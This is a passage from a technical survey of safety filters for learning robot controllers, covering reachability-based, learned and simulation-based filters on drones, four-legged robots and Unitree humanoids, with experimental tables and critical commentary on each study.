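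These results fit the theorem, but they leave out what it took to obtain the filter. The filter's networks trained for two million steps beforehand, 20 times as long as the goal controller and 13 times as long as the circle controller. The count of zero violations excludes that training. The simulating filter also had an exact model of the car, and the paper chose the other filter's thresholds by trying several and keeping those with the best returns and fewest violations. Since nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, matching an unfiltered learner doesn't prove that either one reached it.

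### Filters that fall short of perfect

If a filter is too cautious but otherwise consistent, the same proof shows that the learner can still reach the best policy the filter allows, but that policy may be poor. For example, if a robot has to press a button while standing 0.3 m from a wall, and its filter takes over when V falls to 0.49 m, no amount of training will get the robot to the button.

The first claim does not hold for a filter that lets some unsafe actions through. If an unsafe shortcut earns more reward and the filter fails to block it, the learner will tend to use it more often during training, unless the penalty for crashing is large enough to discourage it. A filter that updates its disturbance bound during training, as the drone's did, breaks the assumption that nothing changes. It may later allow an action it blocked earlier, so the learner's old data can be misleading.

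### What happens without the filter

The theorem applies only to the learned policy and the filter together, not to the policy alone. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They used a predictive filter instead of a reachability filter, but their training changes work with either. The filtered controllers also started every run from a state that the filter could keep safe, and were penalized for each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

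| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

When the penalty was small, the drone flew well with the filter and very badly without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed most of this dependence on the filter and barely reduced the filtered return, although the unfiltered return then varied widely between runs. All the controllers still violated the limits when flying without the filter, so a strong penalty does not justify removing it.

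Adding a filter only after training can also reduce performance. The controller trained without one lost 22 points when the filter was switched on, partly because the figure of eight itself extended beyond the permitted area. Training with the filter raised the return measured with the filter on by up to 7%, but by only 2% compared with the best controller trained with a penalty for violations. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearer benefits were far fewer violations during training and smoother commands. In one comparison, filtered training also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, though each step took about five times as long to compute.

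The same group then trained controllers in a simulator and flew them on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, with the filter on. The best controller trained with the filter scored 316 out of a possible 375. Controllers trained without it scored 264, or 312 if they had been penalized for violations.

### Learning the filter from data

All these filters need either a model or a long period of training in a simulator. Kim and Kim learn a smooth filter from recorded steps alone, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the margin before and after. One network learns the safety value V_θ(x). Another learns how the action affects its rate of change, in the form

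a(x)·u − max over u′ of a(x)·u′ + b(x).

Here a(x) describes how strongly each input raises the value, and b(x) is the best achievable rate. In the wall example, a is the robot's speed v and b is zero, which gives −v(1 − u). The filter then solves a quadratic program to apply the blending condition to this rate. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter uses the one that raises the learned value fastest. During training, the discount factor rises from about 0.9 per step to 0.9999.

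Kim and Kim paired the filter with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, on tasks that reward risky behaviour. One robot had to balance a two-part pole on a cart while earning reward for moving far from the centre or for moving fast. The other was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward without tilting or sinking too far. On both robots, the filtered learner failed much less often than PPO alone, PPO with an adjustable penalty for violations, and PPO with an earlier learned filter. It also reached higher returns sooner. Kim and Kim present these results as learning curves without totals, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state.

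They also tried their learned value in a filter that switched abruptly to the fallback, and found it unsuitable for such unstable robots. A smooth filter blocks some safe actions, so it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, but a learner with limited time may still do better with it than with an abrupt one. But the comparison used only one switching threshold, and a lower one might have performed differently.

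After training, the quadratic program had no solution in 0.23% of a million calls on Hopper, and always had one on the other systems. Hopper's foot strikes the ground, which breaks the method's assumption of smooth motion. The filter also has to learn from its own failures. Its networks start with random values, and a training run ends whenever the robot violates the limit. All the tests were in simulation, so they don't show how many falls training would require on a physical robot.

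### Getting back to the start

The theorem assumes that every training run begins in the safe set. A simulator can place the robot there, but a physical robot may end a run stuck or far from its charger, and a person has to fetch it. In *Back to Base*, Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that also returns the robot to a chosen region before the run ends.

With r(x) again positive inside the target region, the value function solves the usual Hamilton-Jacobi inequality but starts from a different final condition:

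V(x,T) = min{l(x), r(x)}.

V(x,t) is then positive only if the robot can avoid failure and be inside the region at time T. The filter uses the blending condition with a time term added:

∂V/∂t + ∇V · f ≥ −γV.

The time term matters because the set of acceptable states shrinks as the deadline approaches. A robot 6 metres from its charger with a top speed of 2 m/s needs at least 3 seconds to return. With 15 seconds left, it can explore further, but with 3 seconds left, it must already be heading straight back. The method assumes the robot can stay safely in the region once it arrives, which is reasonable for a charging station.

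Begzadić and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole. The cart had to stay on its track, and one range of pole angles was forbidden, so the pole could swing up in only one direction. Each run lasted 15 seconds and had to end with the cart in a narrow strip and everything nearly at rest. Five training runs with each method gave these results:

| Method | Unsafe runs | Ended in the start region |
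|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.437% | No |
| Filter that only avoids failure | 0.563% | No |
| Filter that also returns the cart | 0.070% | Yes |
| The same, with each run starting where the last one ended | 0.000% | Yes |

The unfiltered figure is high because the forbidden states had no consequences in the simulator, so the learner had no reason to avoid them. The filtered percentages are consistent with eight failures and one failure in 1,420 runs, too few to show that returning the cart also makes it safer. More importantly, training in the last row continued without anyone resetting the cart.

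All four learners earned similar rewards over the first 10 seconds of each run. The comparison leaves out the last 5 seconds because the returning cart has to give up the task to get back in time. A physical robot would not be practising the task while it returned. Begzadić and colleagues also say that a controller trained this way still needs the filter after training. Their cart has only four state variables and an exact model, and they leave larger robots and partly unknown dynamics to future work.

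## How well has it worked on four-legged robots?

A typical four-legged robot has three motors in each leg, and a full description of its motion takes 36 state variables. A filter can avoid most of these variables by modeling only how the body moves across the floor and leaving the legs to a walking controller, but then it protects only against collisions. Preventing falls requires a model that includes the joints, and engineers have only recently tried such filters on real robots.

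### Running past obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a 12-kilogram Unitree Go1 robot run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. The nominal controller is a learned "agile policy" that sends targets directly to the robot's 12 joints. Its training rewarded speed and penalised collisions, so it avoids most obstacles but not all. The team ran this policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and used the recordings to train a network that predicts when the policy will fail.

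The network learns a reach-avoid value, which is positive only if the robot will reach its goal without hitting anything. Training uses the cautious reach-avoid update of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.999999. It uses the agile policy's own action instead of searching for the best one. The network's inputs are the body's velocity and turning rates, the goal's position, and the distances to the nearest obstacles along 11 rays in front of the robot. A second network estimates those distances from a depth camera.

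The margin function l caused a problem because it jumps from 1 to −1 when a simulated collision happens. He and his colleagues smoothed the jump by lowering l gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. With this change, the filtered robot collided in 5.7% of simulated runs, compared with 14.7% without it.

When the value drops to 0.05, the filter searches for a body velocity that would bring the robot closest to its goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the value above 0.05. The search follows the network's slopes and takes at most five steps. A learned "recovery policy" then tries to reach that velocity as quickly as possible, and may drop the robot onto its knees to brake.

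The simulated test used eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes. Speeds are for successful episodes only. The last row shows a policy trained with an adjustable collision penalty and no filter.

| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
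| Agile policy with filter | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Penalty-trained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The filter prevented about three quarters of the collisions and slowed the robot only a little, but it hardly raised the success rate because many more episodes timed out. He and colleagues explain that densely packed obstacles can form dead ends, and their policy can't plan a way out of them.

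On the real robot, He and colleagues tested the system ten times in each of three places: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. It succeeded nine or ten times in each. Its one collision in the corridor happened because the camera network missed objects in the poor light. The robot also dodged people and a moving stroller, although its value network had learned only from stationary obstacles. They warn that an object moving faster than the robot can run under its recovery policy may still hit the robot.

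### A filter that doesn't depend on the controller

The value in *Agile But Safe* belongs to one policy, so a new policy needs a new network. Lin and colleagues wanted a filter that would work with any controller on the same robot. They reduced the Go1 to three state variables, its position (p₁, p₂) and its heading θ:

dp₁/dt = v cos θ + d₁, dp₂/dt = v sin θ + d₂, dθ/dt = w + d₃.

The filter can set the forward speed v between 0 and 2 m/s and the turning rate w up to 2 rad/s in either direction. A separate walking controller moves the legs. The disturbance covers things like slipping and slow legs.

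This model lets the robot change speed instantly. Without a disturbance it could always stop on the spot, and the value function V would equal the distance to the nearest obstacle. V is therefore conservative only because of the disturbance bound. If the robot faces a long wall and may drift towards it at 0.5 m/s, stopping isn't enough, and the robot has to turn until it can walk away faster than it drifts. Even turning at full rate, it ends up about 0.42 m closer to the wall before it can move away, so it can't be sure of avoiding a collision if it starts any closer than that. With a drift of 1 m/s, the distance is 0.91 m. If the heading can also drift at 2 radians per second, the disturbance can cancel the turn, and the robot can't get away.

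To produce training data, Lin and colleagues gave each of their 1,000 training layouts and 100 validation layouts a random disturbance bound and solved for V on a grid of 600,000 points covering 10 by 10 metres. This took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. They then trained the network to predict V and its slopes from the disturbance bound and a lidar scan of 100 rays covering the full circle. Training took eight hours.

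The running filter repeats four steps:

1. It takes the robot's position and heading two seconds ago, calculates where the commands since then should have led, and divides the error by two seconds. If the robot should have walked 3 metres and has walked 2.6, the disturbance is 0.2 m/s.
2. It collects these estimates over the last two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the disturbance bound to the size of their mean plus two standard deviations.
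3. It gives the network this bound and the latest scan. If the predicted value is above 0.49 m, the threshold set by calibration, the nominal command goes through.
4. Otherwise, it solves a quadratic program for a new speed and turning rate.

The quadratic program minimises

(distance from the nominal command)² + 1000 · s²,

subject to ∇V · f ≥ −s under the worst disturbance, with s ≥ 0. The term s lets the program return an answer even when no command can keep V from falling. This matters when the estimated disturbance is very large, but the resulting command may not be safe.

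The disturbance estimate also lags. A slippery patch changes the estimate only after the robot starts to slide on it, so the robot may hit something before the filter adapts.

### Obstacle courses in simulation

Lin and colleagues tested their filter on three controllers. The first was a naive planner that headed for the goal and ignored obstacles. The second planned four seconds ahead by comparing 1,000 random command sequences on a map. The third was the agile policy from *Agile But Safe*, which they also tested with its original filter. The robot had to cross 10 metres with four randomly placed obstacles. Its payload and the floor's friction differed from normal in every run.

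Each row covers 100 runs. The speed and the activation rate are averages over the successful ones.

| Controller | Filter | Succeeded | Collided | Speed | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | None | 20% | 80% | 1.70 m/s | 0 |
| Naive planner | Lin and colleagues | 91% | 8% | 1.04 m/s | 0.47 |
| Sampling planner | None | 72% | 28% | 1.36 m/s | 0 |
| Sampling planner | Lin and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0.97 m/s | 0.42 |
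| Agile policy | None | 75% | 25% | 2.10 m/s | 0 |
| Agile policy | He and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 2.03 m/s | 0.03 |
| Agile policy | Lin and colleagues | 91% | 9% | 1.22 m/s | 0.59 |

The naive planner is the clearest test because the filter has to do all the obstacle avoidance. The filter raised the success rate from 20% to 91%, but changed almost half of the commands. With the agile policy, it prevented nearly two thirds of the collisions but slowed the robot by more than 40%, which would make a robot bought for its agility much less useful.

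Two further versions of the filter help explain these results. Without the disturbance estimate, the naive planner succeeded in only 21% of runs, hardly better than with no filter. The agile policy did worse with this version than with no filter, succeeding in 40% of runs, colliding in 35% and running out of time in the rest. Without calibration, the agile policy succeeded in 81% of runs at 1.70 m/s. The 0.49 m threshold therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement in the agile policy's success rate and more than half of its lost speed.

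### A maze with an oily floor

In the hardware test, the Go1 walked through a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half the runs, an oil-soaked tarp covered the floor just before the first obstacle. Lin and colleagues paired the two planners with a learned walking controller and with one supplied by Unitree. Each number is the count of successes in ten runs.

| Controller | Filter | Normal floor | Slippery floor |
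|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy | None | 9 | 1 |
| Agile policy | He and colleagues | 9 | 2 |
| Agile policy | Lin and colleagues | 10 | 8 |
| Sampling planner, learned walking | None | 5 | 1 |
| Sampling planner, learned walking | Lin and colleagues | 9 | 8 |
| Naive planner, learned walking | None | 0 | 0 |
| Naive planner, learned walking | Lin and colleagues | 9 | 8 |
| Sampling planner, Unitree walking | None | 5 | 0 |
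| Sampling planner, Unitree walking | Lin and colleagues | 10 | 9 |
| Naive planner, Unitree walking | None | 0 | 0 |
| Naive planner, Unitree walking | Lin and colleagues | 9 | 7 |

On the slippery floor, the robot succeeded in 2 of 50 runs across the five controllers without a filter, and in 40 of 50 with the new one. Nine of the ten failures with the new filter were collisions. Each controller had only ten runs per condition, so a difference between 9 and 10 successes means nothing, but the improvement on the slippery floor is large enough to leave little doubt that the filter helped. The strongest evidence for the design is that the same filter worked with every combination of planner and walking controller without retraining.

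With the agile policy on the normal floor, the filter again slowed the robot, from an average of 1.67 to 0.94 m/s, and was active in 64% of steps.

The robot sometimes stalled in cluttered spaces. A walking controller that follows commands poorly, a delayed position estimate or a slippery floor can produce a large disturbance bound. The tubes around nearby obstacles then grow until no route is left between them. To get the robot through narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues dropped the calibrated threshold and discarded all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, so the filter had no information about obstacles to the side. The corridor walks therefore don't test the filter that produced the results in the table.

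### What the comparison measures

On the slippery floor, the system with the optimal value function succeeded 8 times, and the one whose value function describes a single policy succeeded twice. Lin and colleagues credit the optimal value function with reducing unnecessary interventions. But the two systems differ in several other ways, and no run changed only the value function, so those other differences may explain the gap.

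The disturbance estimate probably matters most on a slippery floor. During training, He and colleagues varied friction, but their value network has no input for the friction of the current floor. In the maze, their filter was active in only 3% of steps on the oily tarp, and it acted too late. In simulation, the optimal value function without a disturbance estimate succeeded 40% of the time, against 80% for the rival system. With the estimate but without calibration, it succeeded 81% of the time, about the same as the rival, but was slower.

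The new filter also took over from the agile policy more than half of the time, with an activation rate of 0.59. The agile policy commands joints, but the filter corrects commands for speed and turning rate, so it needed another source of commands. Whenever the filter intervened, the sampling planner proposed a command, the quadratic program adjusted it, and the recovery policy from *Agile But Safe* carried it out. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the planner, which had a map.

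Third, the two values differ in what counts as failure. The reach-avoid value is negative if the agile policy won't reach its goal, even when no collision is likely. In a simulated dead end, the rival system intervened unnecessarily, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the limits of the agile policy. The requirement to reach the goal may have contributed, since the value is negative wherever the robot stands if the policy can't get it out. Lin and colleagues also turned off their own filter's calibration for that test to make the filter less cautious.

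The test conditions may also have favoured the new filter slightly. Lin and colleagues say that the friction and payload stayed within the range used to train the rival. But He and colleagues, who developed the rival, list friction factors from 0.4 to 1.1, and some of the simulated floors had values from 1.25 to 1.5. The two groups may define the factor differently. Even so, the tests support the narrower conclusion that an explicit, frequently updated disturbance bound makes a large difference when the floor changes, but also slows the robot.

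### Simulating the next fall

Neither of these filters protects the robot's balance. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built one that does, using all 36 state variables and all 12 joint commands. They describe their work as the first successful demonstration of a full-order safety filter on legged robots. The failure set contains every state in which a part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground.

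The researchers extended ISAACS, the adversarial training method described earlier, to a reach-avoid problem. The fallback policy has to bring the robot to a low stance on all four legs without falling, and a simple controller can then hold it there. The adversary may push any point on the torso in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

Instead of relying on the trained critic, the filter uses a physics simulator while the robot walks:

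1. It simulates the nominal controller's next action from the robot's current state.
2. It lets the fallback policy control the simulated robot for up to three seconds while the learned adversary pushes it.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the stable stance without falling, the nominal controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the real robot switches to the fallback policy.

A simulated fall is stronger evidence than a simulated success because it gives a concrete example of a push, within the assumed bound, that would defeat the fallback if the filter waited. A success shows only that this adversary failed, and a better one might have caused a fall. The critic's output, by contrast, doesn't include a specific future that an engineer can inspect.

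The method simulates only one future per check, so it is fast enough to run on one laptop processor core. The robot queried an external computer about 3.5 times a second, and the wireless connection accounted for around 70% of the delay.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 with a hand-designed walking controller. In one test, a person pulled the robot with a rope while it crossed flat ground. In another, it crossed a small area with a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, although training had included only flat ground.

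| Filter | Runs without a fall, tugging | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground | Time to cross uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |
| Critic with a threshold | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |

The gameplay filter failed in three runs, and the lowest peak force among them was 52.7 newtons, just above the bound. On uneven ground, the robot never fell with the filter, but it took two and a half times as long as it did without one. The activation rate there was only 0.19, which makes the delay look much smaller than it was.

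On a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter kept the robot upright in 8 of 10 runs and withstood one pull of 215 newtons. The hand-designed walking controller fell in all ten, but Unitree's controller, with no safety filter, stayed up in 7 of 10. Both the filter and Unitree's controller passed all five of their runs in which the force stayed within 50 newtons. The filter therefore made a fragile controller about as robust as a good commercial one, which is useful but less impressive than the comparison with the fragile controller alone suggests. Nguyen and colleagues caution that hand-applied tugs can't be repeated exactly.

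Their simulated stress test was harsher. For each controller and filter, they trained a new adversary to exploit its weaknesses and then played 1,000 games. The gameplay filter avoided a fall in 84 to 89% of games under random forces, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to beat it. The critic-based filter avoided a fall in 44% of games against its own adversary, but in only 10% against the one trained for the gameplay filter.

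So the adversary inside the filter had missed many damaging pushes. A person with a rope is unlikely to find them, which explains how the same filter did so well in the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that, without stronger theory, the method shouldn't be relied on alone in a system whose failure would be unacceptable.

Training against an adversary still improves robustness. Nguyen and colleagues pulled the S40 from several directions to find the largest force each policy could withstand. Their adversarially trained fallback policy withstood between 100 and 150 newtons, compared with 43 to 72 for one trained on random disturbances. In *MAGICS*, the adversarially trained controller was also consistently more robust to tugs on a four-legged robot than one trained for robustness without an adversary.

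The gameplay filter receives no information about obstacles, so it leaves collision avoidance to the nominal controller. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses whole-body simulation to avoid collisions on a Go2. Three times a second, its filter simulates the next five footsteps and changes where the feet will land if any part of the robot would hit an obstacle. One baseline in its experiments is a reachability filter that models the robot as a unicycle, so it can't represent a leg swinging into a box.

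### Jumps and landings

Standard reachability assumes that the state changes smoothly. A jumping robot breaks this assumption because it can push against the ground while standing but not while flying. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, handle such changes by giving each mode q its own value function. If the robot can choose when to switch, then in the signs used here

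V(x,q) = min{l(x), max{value of staying in q, best value after a switch}}.

If the robot has to switch modes, for example because its feet have left the ground, it can't choose to stay in its current mode. The computing time grows with the square of the number of modes, and still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The filter first checks the nominal controller's proposed switch and replaces it if the value after the switch would be negative. It then applies the usual least-restrictive rule to the motor commands. In simulation, Borquez, Peng and Bansal tested it on a one-kilogram robot with a half-metre leg and four state variables. The nominal controller pushed the robot straight towards obstacles taller than its leg. The filter intervened only when a collision was close, making the robot jump over the obstacle. It intervened earlier for the second obstacle because the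 robot was still coming down from the first jump. Each check took about 0.16 milliseconds.

This filter was run only in simulation. The experiments on a real four-legged robot instead used a controller, derived from the same theory, that reaches a goal while avoiding failure. That controller chooses every action itself, so the experiments don't test how well the filter corrects another controller, though they do support the method of computing with modes.

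*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a filter on a Go2 that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, in simulation and in hardware. The filter adjusted the actions of the robot's walking policy. The model has 36 state variables, and the margin function combines trunk height, body tilt and the force of any contact not made by the feet. In simulation, a learned adversary also pushed the torso with up to 30 newtons.

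The paper compared filters with three definitions of success over 1,000 simulated episodes each. A filter that only avoided failure rarely got the robot across, because the robot could satisfy it by staying on the near side. A reach-avoid filter often got the robot to the far side, but its task ended on arrival, when the robot might still be landing badly. The third filter required the robot to cross, land and then remain safe, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two.

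## How well has it worked on humanoids?

A humanoid carries most of its weight high above two small feet, so it falls more easily than a four-legged robot. As on four-legged robots, some filters steer the robot around obstacles by changing its velocity commands, and others predict or prevent falls. The main test robot is the Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, weighs 35 kilograms and has 29 joints in the version most laboratories use.

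### Steering around a bin

In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) built a filter that can change a G1's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Pre-trained networks condense readings from a camera, a LiDAR or both into a latent state, a compact numerical description of the scene. A safety critic learns from that state with the one-step discounted update. The margin function is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre, so coming within a metre counts as failure. If the critic's value for the nominal command falls below a threshold, a learned fallback policy takes over.

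The simulated tests used a digital copy of Li's laboratory. The nominal controller steered the robot straight toward its goal and ignored obstacles. Most runs had one or two blue bins near the robot's path.

| Sensors | Succeeded | Collided | Average speed | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% | 49% | 0.40 m/s | 0 |
| Camera | 72% | 30% | 0.39 m/s | 0.23 |
| LiDAR | 79% | 20% | 0.39 m/s | 0.37 |
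| Both | 79% | 18% | 0.42 m/s | 0.29 |

The filter with both sensors prevented almost two thirds of the collisions without slowing the robot. But the first two rows can't be quite right. Li defines a success as a run that reaches every waypoint without a collision, so the success and collision rates can't add up to more than 100%. They add up to 104% without a filter and 102% with the camera, which is too much to be rounding error. The errors are small compared with the improvement, but they make differences of a few points unreliable.

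The robot also often entered the region the filter was supposed to keep it out of. With both sensors, its closest approach averaged 0.84 metres from its body to the centre of the bin. The one-metre margin probably prevented many collisions by leaving room for the filter's mistakes.

Li then tested the filters on a real G1 in ten layouts, each with a bin close to the robot's direct path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. Next, Li drove the robot by remote control to record 157 trajectories, trained the filters further on them, and repeated the test. Each number is a count out of ten runs.

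| Sensors | Succeeded, before | Collided, before | Succeeded, after | Collided, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| LiDAR | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The extra training helped all three filters. The difference between 7 and 8 successes in ten runs is too small to establish that adding a camera to the LiDAR helps. The gap between LiDAR and the camera is larger and appears in every test. A robot limited to about 0.5 m/s can stop in a short distance, so the hardest part of this task is probably judging how far away the bin is, which LiDAR measures directly.

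Li also tried versions that predicted the next latent state before checking safety. Prediction reduced the collision rate in simulation from 30% to 27% with the camera but raised it from 20% to 23% with LiDAR. On the real robot after the extra training, the camera filter had one more success with prediction, and the other two filters had the same number as without it.

All of these tests used the same kind of blue bin, in the laboratory that the simulator copied. Li leaves other obstacles to future work.

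### Predicting a fall

A value function for balance has to depend on the state of the whole body, and the one-step update learns such a function slowly. If a robot takes 50 control steps a second and falls two seconds after a push, information about the fall has to pass back through 100 states, one per update.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, instead use stretches of recorded motion of random length. They estimate V^π, the safety value under a given policy π. For each recorded state, converted to the signs used here, the method works as follows:

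1. Draw a number of steps n. The chance of stopping after each step is 1 − λ, so the average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
2. Find the smallest margin l among the next n recorded states, counting the present one.
3. With probability δⁿ, also look up the network's value for the state that follows, and keep the smaller number. Otherwise, leave that value out.
4. Move the network's value for the present state towards the result.

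Step 3 makes the update a contraction. Suppose two guesses at V^π differ by at most 1 metre. Taking the minimum with the same recorded margins can't widen that difference, and the guesses affect the target only with probability δⁿ. On average, the largest difference therefore shrinks at least by the factor

average of δⁿ = (1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ),

which is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99. For a robot standing 0.6 metres from a wall, a wrong first guess of −5 becomes about −2.2 after one average update. The one-step update with γ = 0.99 gives −4.94.

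Without the later value, the target doesn't account for failures after step n, so the learned value can be too high. Chen and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as λ approaches 1. At λ = δ = 0.99, it is already smaller than with one-step discounting. Suppose the margin is 0.5 until the robot falls and −0.5 when it does. The one-step solution with γ = 0.99 stops marking the robot as safe 1.4 seconds before the fall, while the multi-step solution stops about 3.3 seconds before.

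Chen and colleagues tested the method on a G1 as it walked on flat ground, walked on rough ground, or walked while balls flew at it. On flat ground, the simulated robot counted as having failed if its body dropped below 0.2 metres or leaned more than 45 degrees. For the hardware tests, they trained the networks in simulation, then pushed the real robot or threw balls at it and applied the networks to the recordings.

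The table compares λ = 0.99 with the one-step update. "Warning time" is the time between the first predicted failure and the actual one, as a share of the longest warning possible in that run. "Missed states" are states the network marked as safe but that led to failure.

| Test | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, multi-step | Missed states, one-step | Missed states, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
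| Simulated, flat ground | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulated, rough ground | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Simulated, flying balls | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Real, flat ground | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Real, flying balls | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

Neither measure counts false alarms, so a network that always predicted failure would score perfectly on both. The errors in the predicted values suggest this didn't happen. On simulated flat ground, the mean squared error was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for the one-step method.

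The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. In simulation, both methods trained for only 2,000 steps, so the results show that the new method learns much faster, but not how good the old one could eventually become. For the hardware tests, only the new method's networks trained with additional error terms. Part of the improvement may come from those terms and other differences in training, because the new method did better even with λ = 0, when it also looks just one step ahead. Its warning time for real flying balls was then 41%, compared with 14% for the old method.

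Looking further ahead wasn't always better. For pushes to the real robot on flat ground, λ = 0.5, which looks only two steps ahead on average, gave slightly more warning than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy joint and balance sensors make long predictions unreliable. The longer horizon did better with the balls, which followed smooth paths that a motion-capture system measured accurately.

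### From a warning to a filter

λ-reachability is a monitor. It estimates whether the current walking policy will fail, but it supplies no fallback policy and doesn't estimate whether one could still save the robot. By the time the walking policy's value turns negative, the fallback may be unable to help, or the fallback might have coped with a much harder push. An engineer could instead use the same method to learn the value of the fallback policy, and switch to it while that value is still positive.

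Chen and colleagues suggest also using their targets in actor-critic training, so that the fallback improves along with its value. This would take some care, because a recording made under an earlier actor may include a fall that the current one would avoid.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, learn the value of a fixed fallback, a policy trained to bring the G1 to a balanced standstill. With r(x) positive when the robot is upright and nearly still, and negative otherwise, their value is

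V(x) = the average, over many simulations from x, of the highest r(x) reached within 3 seconds.

The simulations vary friction, body mass, motor response and sensor noise. Feng and colleagues use the average instead of the worst case because several worst-case disturbances acting together could overpower a humanoid, leaving almost no state that counts as recoverable. This weakens the guarantee, since an average can be positive even when some of the simulated recoveries fail.

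The main difficulty is finding the right training data. A simulator can't simply place a humanoid in random poses, because a foot may end up inside the floor and the resulting forces are nonsense. Ordinary walking, on the other hand, rarely brings the robot near the limit of what it can recover from. Feng and colleagues therefore search for useful states in rounds:

1. They run the balancing policy from known states and train the value network on the results.
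2. A second network estimates how unfamiliar each state is.
3. They train an explorer to steer the robot into unfamiliar states while avoiding those that the value network confidently marks as lost. The explorer can adjust the hip joints and push the torso with up to 50 newtons.
4. They run the balancing policy from the new states, add the results to the data and repeat.

The value network learns from random multi-step targets like those in λ-reachability, together with averages over 32 complete simulations. Thirty rounds took about six hours. Feng and colleagues then tested the network on states produced by one-second, 100-newton pushes. Over the rounds, the share of recoverable states it correctly identified rose from 67% to 89% overall and from 43% to 87% among the hardest states. About 94% of the states it classified as recoverable were in fact recoverable.

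During walking, the monitor switches to the balancing policy when the value drops below 0.2 or the state is too unfamiliar. The simulated test applied a push of random length to the robot's pelvis, torso or foot. Each row covers 4,096 runs with each policy. The "degraded" walking policy had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

| Longest push | Normal policy: fell without monitor | Fell with monitor | Monitor switched | Degraded policy: fell without monitor | Fell with monitor | Monitor switched |
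|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% | 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 43.6% | 16.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall but prevented only about a quarter of them under the longest pushes. Out of 100 such runs, it switched in about 20. The robot still fell in 9 of those, avoided a fall in 3, and would probably have stayed up anyway in the other 8. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining falls to the harsh variation in their simulator and expect fewer on a real robot, but their hardware demonstration didn't measure a fall rate.

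The larger improvement with the degraded policy is harder to interpret because the monitor switched in more than nine runs out of ten, including many that would not have ended in a fall. The result mainly compares a good balancing policy with a walking policy that can barely use its sensors. Such frequent switching could still protect an expensive robot while engineers develop a new controller, which is one of the uses Feng and colleagues have in mind.

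### Can the robot stop safely?

Cutting the power can stop an industrial arm, but it makes a humanoid collapse. A humanoid's emergency stop has to be a controlled movement into a stable stance, and that movement won't work from every state. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a given stopping policy will succeed. They simulate the stop from many states of a task and record whether the robot reaches the stance without falling, hitting something or exceeding a joint limit. They then train a neural network to predict the outcome.

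The G1 picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. The stopping policy has no information about the robot's surroundings, so the robot could be balanced and still be unable to stop safely. The usual failure was an arm hitting something while the legs stood still.

Most states in such a task are easy to classify, so Sun and colleagues save simulation time by sampling more heavily from the parts of each trajectory where the current network makes large errors. Trained on about 7,300 samples chosen this way, the network recognised 88% of the states from which a stop would fail. A network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced samples recognised 78%, and one trained on 12,600 recognised 89%.

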